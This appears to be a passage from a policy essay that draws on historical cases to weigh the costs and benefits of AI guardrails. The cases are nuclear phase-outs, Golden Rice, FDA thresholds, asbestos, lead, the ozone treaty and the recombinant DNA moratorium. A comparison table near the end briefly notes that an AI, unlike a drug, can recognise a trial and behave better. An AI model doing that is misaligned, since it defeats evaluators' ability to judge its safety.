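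The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still reports more deaths in very cold weather, but its abstract no longer includes the comparison with the accident.

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010–2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output with and without the closures (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even when the model allowed for faster investment in renewables. Most of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution.

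If a serious accident would cost Germany €500 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the closures would have to lower the yearly chance of one by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points to break even. That would mean the closed reactors, had they kept running, would have had one serious accident about every 60 to 170 years. Jarvis and his co-authors think policymakers would have to overestimate the danger significantly to believe the closures were worth their cost.

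Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that an earlier version of this estimate counted pollution deaths only among residents of Germany, which would understate the cost, and that the benefit of the phase-out depends on the accident probability an analyst chooses. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the energy researcher Mark Delucchi objected that everyone already knew coal was likely to do more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world needs in the long run. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths without the phase-out. The studies use different methods, but both find that the closures did substantial harm because coal replaced much of the lost power.

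### Delaying a crop and testing drugs

Japan and Germany withdrew a technology already in use, whereas governments kept farmers from planting Golden Rice in the first place. Scientists had added two genes to the rice so that its grains would contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

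Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. They assumed that farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002, and took their estimate of its health benefits from the pessimistic scenario of an earlier study.

They then used Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value to infer from the delay how large a loss the Indian government must have feared. The rice's net benefit, meaning its health benefits minus its ordinary costs, was $2.76 billion. They assumed a 50% chance that the government's fears would prove unfounded and an average of ten years to find out. Under these assumptions, the government should approve the rice at once only if the feared loss is below 61% of the net benefit. If the government could learn nothing by waiting,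 the limit would be 100%. Since India did not approve the rice, the feared loss must have been at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year for a decade.

This "perceived cost" includes political pressure as well as fears about safety. It was inferred rather than measured, and the inference holds only if the government was weighing costs and benefits as the model assumes.

Critics objected that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002 and that there were other ways to supply vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so developers had to breed a single insertion into local varieties instead of testing several at once. Wesseler and Zilberman also argued that vitamin A deficiency remained severe in South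 Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the alternatives would probably be expensive.

Regulation probably accounts for part of the ten-year delay, and the loss it caused depends heavily on how large that part is. Each year of delay caused a loss of about 204,000 healthy years, before discounting. If ordinary breeding problems would have taken up five of the ten years anyway, regulation caused only about half of the loss.

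Drug regulators also make companies wait before selling their products, but they usually have better evidence. Rejecting a drug that works is a false alarm, and approving a useless drug with side effects is a missed alarm. Regulators usually require trials that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works, then looked for the trial size and passing mark with the lowest expected harm. The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, because people with an advanced case have much more to lose from the rejection of a drug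 that works than from the approval of a useless one. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure and 1.2% for prostate cancer, where the usual standard is therefore too lax. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published the same kind of analysis under the same title.

These modeled results depend on what share of candidate drugs work. If trials detect 80% of the drugs that work and the limit is 27.9%, about a quarter of approved drugs would be useless when half of all candidates work, and about three-quarters when only one in ten does. A laxer standard might also encourage companies to submit worse drugs.

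The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since moved towards related methods. A Bayesian trial combines new results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the FDA published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but did not do the same for drugs until recently. The agency's new draft guidance covers trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. Someone must still decide how high the estimated chance has to be for each disease.

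### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency collected cases of too little precaution in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) and a second volume (2013). In most of them, governments waited decades after the first credible warning to regulate.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. By 1930 a government study had found lung disease in a large share of long-serving asbestos workers, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. Doctors linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1950s and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960. Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999.

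The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate of the harm from this kind of delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building work and compensation. A government that saw only a one-in-four chance that the link was real could have justified spending about 10 billion guilders on a ban in 1965, even without counting the deaths and illnesses prevented.

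In 1924, workers at an American refinery died after handling tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol that made engines run more smoothly. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. After about eight months and a study of 252 workers, the committee found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still be harmful and called for more research, but the lead industry paid for most of the later studies.

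The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme then estimated that the worldwide phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is very approximate because it extrapolates the effects of lead across many countries, but even a tenth of it, sustained for half a century, would be about 6 million deaths.

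These cases provide a count of victims made after the fact, but much less information about what people would have lost under an earlier ban. For asbestos, those losses would have included its use as protection against fire.

### Acting before full proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the hole's cause was still in dispute, and aircraft were collecting the measurements that would settle it.

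The treaty at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten existing limits by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty. By 1992, members had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. The treaty's adjustable limit resembles the moving limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, though it was only ever tightened, because the evidence of harm kept growing.

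Acting early was also cheap. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. On those figures, the treaty was worth signing if the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer had more than about a 0.6% chance of being right.

What would have happened without the treaty can only be estimated. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, unregulated CFCs destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. This is unusually good evidence about an avoided disaster, because the chemistry is well understood. But some of the gases that replaced CFCs under the treaty turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

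### A moratorium that ended

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The first might have enabled bacteria to make new toxins or resist antibiotics. The second would have put DNA from viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that can live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request.

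The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under safeguards matched to the risk. The riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, after experiments suggested that the dangers were much smaller than feared. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

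Several things made the research easy to pause and resume. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants that a funder could withhold. No company yet had a product to defend. The moratorium covered only particular experiments, and the people who asked for it understood the work well enough to design the rules that replaced it. Above all, researchers could test the danger safely, for instance by checking whether bacteria carrying a virus's genes infected mice.

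The pause in selling leaded petrol lasted about eight months, which was too short to reveal the damage lead does over years. Nobody put lasting safeguards or independent research in place when sales resumed.

The moratorium was probably a false alarm, but it did little harm. The safeguards that followed were a heavier burden, because some laboratories had to postpone work until they had suitable facilities. James Watson, one of the eleven signatories, later regretted the whole episode.

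### Counting false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 cases in the literature that someone had called a false alarm, and judged that only four were. These were the US response to a corn disease in the early 1970s, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and restrictions on food irradiation. In the other cases, the danger was real or still uncertain, nobody had regulated it, or the complaint was about something else, such as one risk replacing another. They concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

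The review shows that many well-known stories about overregulation are wrong. It does not show that regulators rarely raise false alarms, because the 88 cases were collected from accusations and were not a sample of regulations. Critics can accuse a regulator only over restrictions they have heard of, and few people write about a product that a company quietly abandoned. Hansen and colleagues also did not count a case as a false alarm while the science was unsettled, which lowers their total.

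Their definition also leaves out much of the harm done by precaution. Reactors can melt down, so Germany's closures would not count as a false alarm, even if coal smoke killed far more people than the closures saved. Golden Rice might not count as one either if its opponents could point to some remaining uncertainty.

Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because a regulator can be right to restrict many products that later prove safe. If nearly all restrictions had proved necessary, regulators would probably have been waiting too long to act.

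The European Environment Agency's cases have the opposite bias, because its editors mostly chose hazards that had already proved harmful. Suppose scientists issue 100 early warnings and ten are correct. A book about only those ten would suggest that ignoring warnings ends in disaster, even though acting on the other 90 would have wasted money. A book about only the 90 would mislead in the opposite direction. To find out how often early warnings are right, researchers would have to record all of them as scientists issue them and track how each turns out, which neither the agency nor Hansen and colleagues did.

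### Disasters that left no record

Economists can estimate the deaths from coal smoke, but they cannot observe the accident that a closed reactor might have had. Studies of precaution therefore tend to measure its costs better than its benefits. The public often has the opposite bias and gives more weight to the benefits. Neidell and colleagues note that nobody can attribute a particular death to higher electricity prices, whereas everyone remembers a nuclear accident. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power.

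The largest gap in the record is extinction. If 1,000 civilisations each adopted ten technologies, and each technology had a 5% chance of destroying its users, about 600 civilisations would survive. Historians in all of them would find that no technology had ever caused extinction, just as they would if there had been no danger. Our survival so far is therefore poor evidence that new technologies are safe, although near misses and the extinction of other species can provide some evidence about the risk.

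The ozone layer may be one of those near misses. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs, and he thought the result would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. Countries had time to act partly because the chemical industry happened to choose chlorine.

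Nearly all the harms in these cases were also limited. Asbestos killed hundreds of thousands of people, but survivors could ban it, compensate victims and study what went wrong. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of what guardrails cost, how long governments take to act and how easily they can reverse their decisions, but poor evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much a guardrail would reduce that chance.

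### How closely the cases resemble AI

| Case | What makes it similar to AI | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear closures** | An alarming accident leads to demands for a halt, and restriction has side effects elsewhere | Engineers could estimate accident rates from decades of operation, and coal could replace the electricity |
| **Golden Rice** | Many of those who lose from a delay have no say in it | Nobody was racing to grow the rice first, and researchers could estimate its benefits fairly well |
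| **Drug approval** | Regulators can test a product before release and vary the standard with what is at stake | A bad drug mainly harms those who take it, and a drug cannot recognise a trial and behave better |
| **Asbestos and lead** | Profitable products spread widely while the evidence was incomplete | Harm grew with exposure, so even a late ban saved many lives |
| **Ozone depletion** | The danger was global, and a few companies made most of the product | Substitutes did the same job, and giving up CFCs cost no country a military advantage |
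| **Recombinant DNA** | Researchers asked for limits before anyone had come to harm | The field had almost no commercial investment, and a paused laboratory lost little to its rivals |

Some of these similarities depend on which guardrail a government is considering. A release test for one model is much like a drug trial, and delays a single product. A ban on superintelligence is more like closing every nuclear reactor, except that nobody knows what people would use instead or how much they would lose.

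AI also resembles recombinant DNA less than it once did, because companies now have much more money at stake, which makes a voluntary pause far harder to arrange. But if Amodei is right that earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, a pause then might have ended, like the one in 1925, before anyone could learn what they needed to know.
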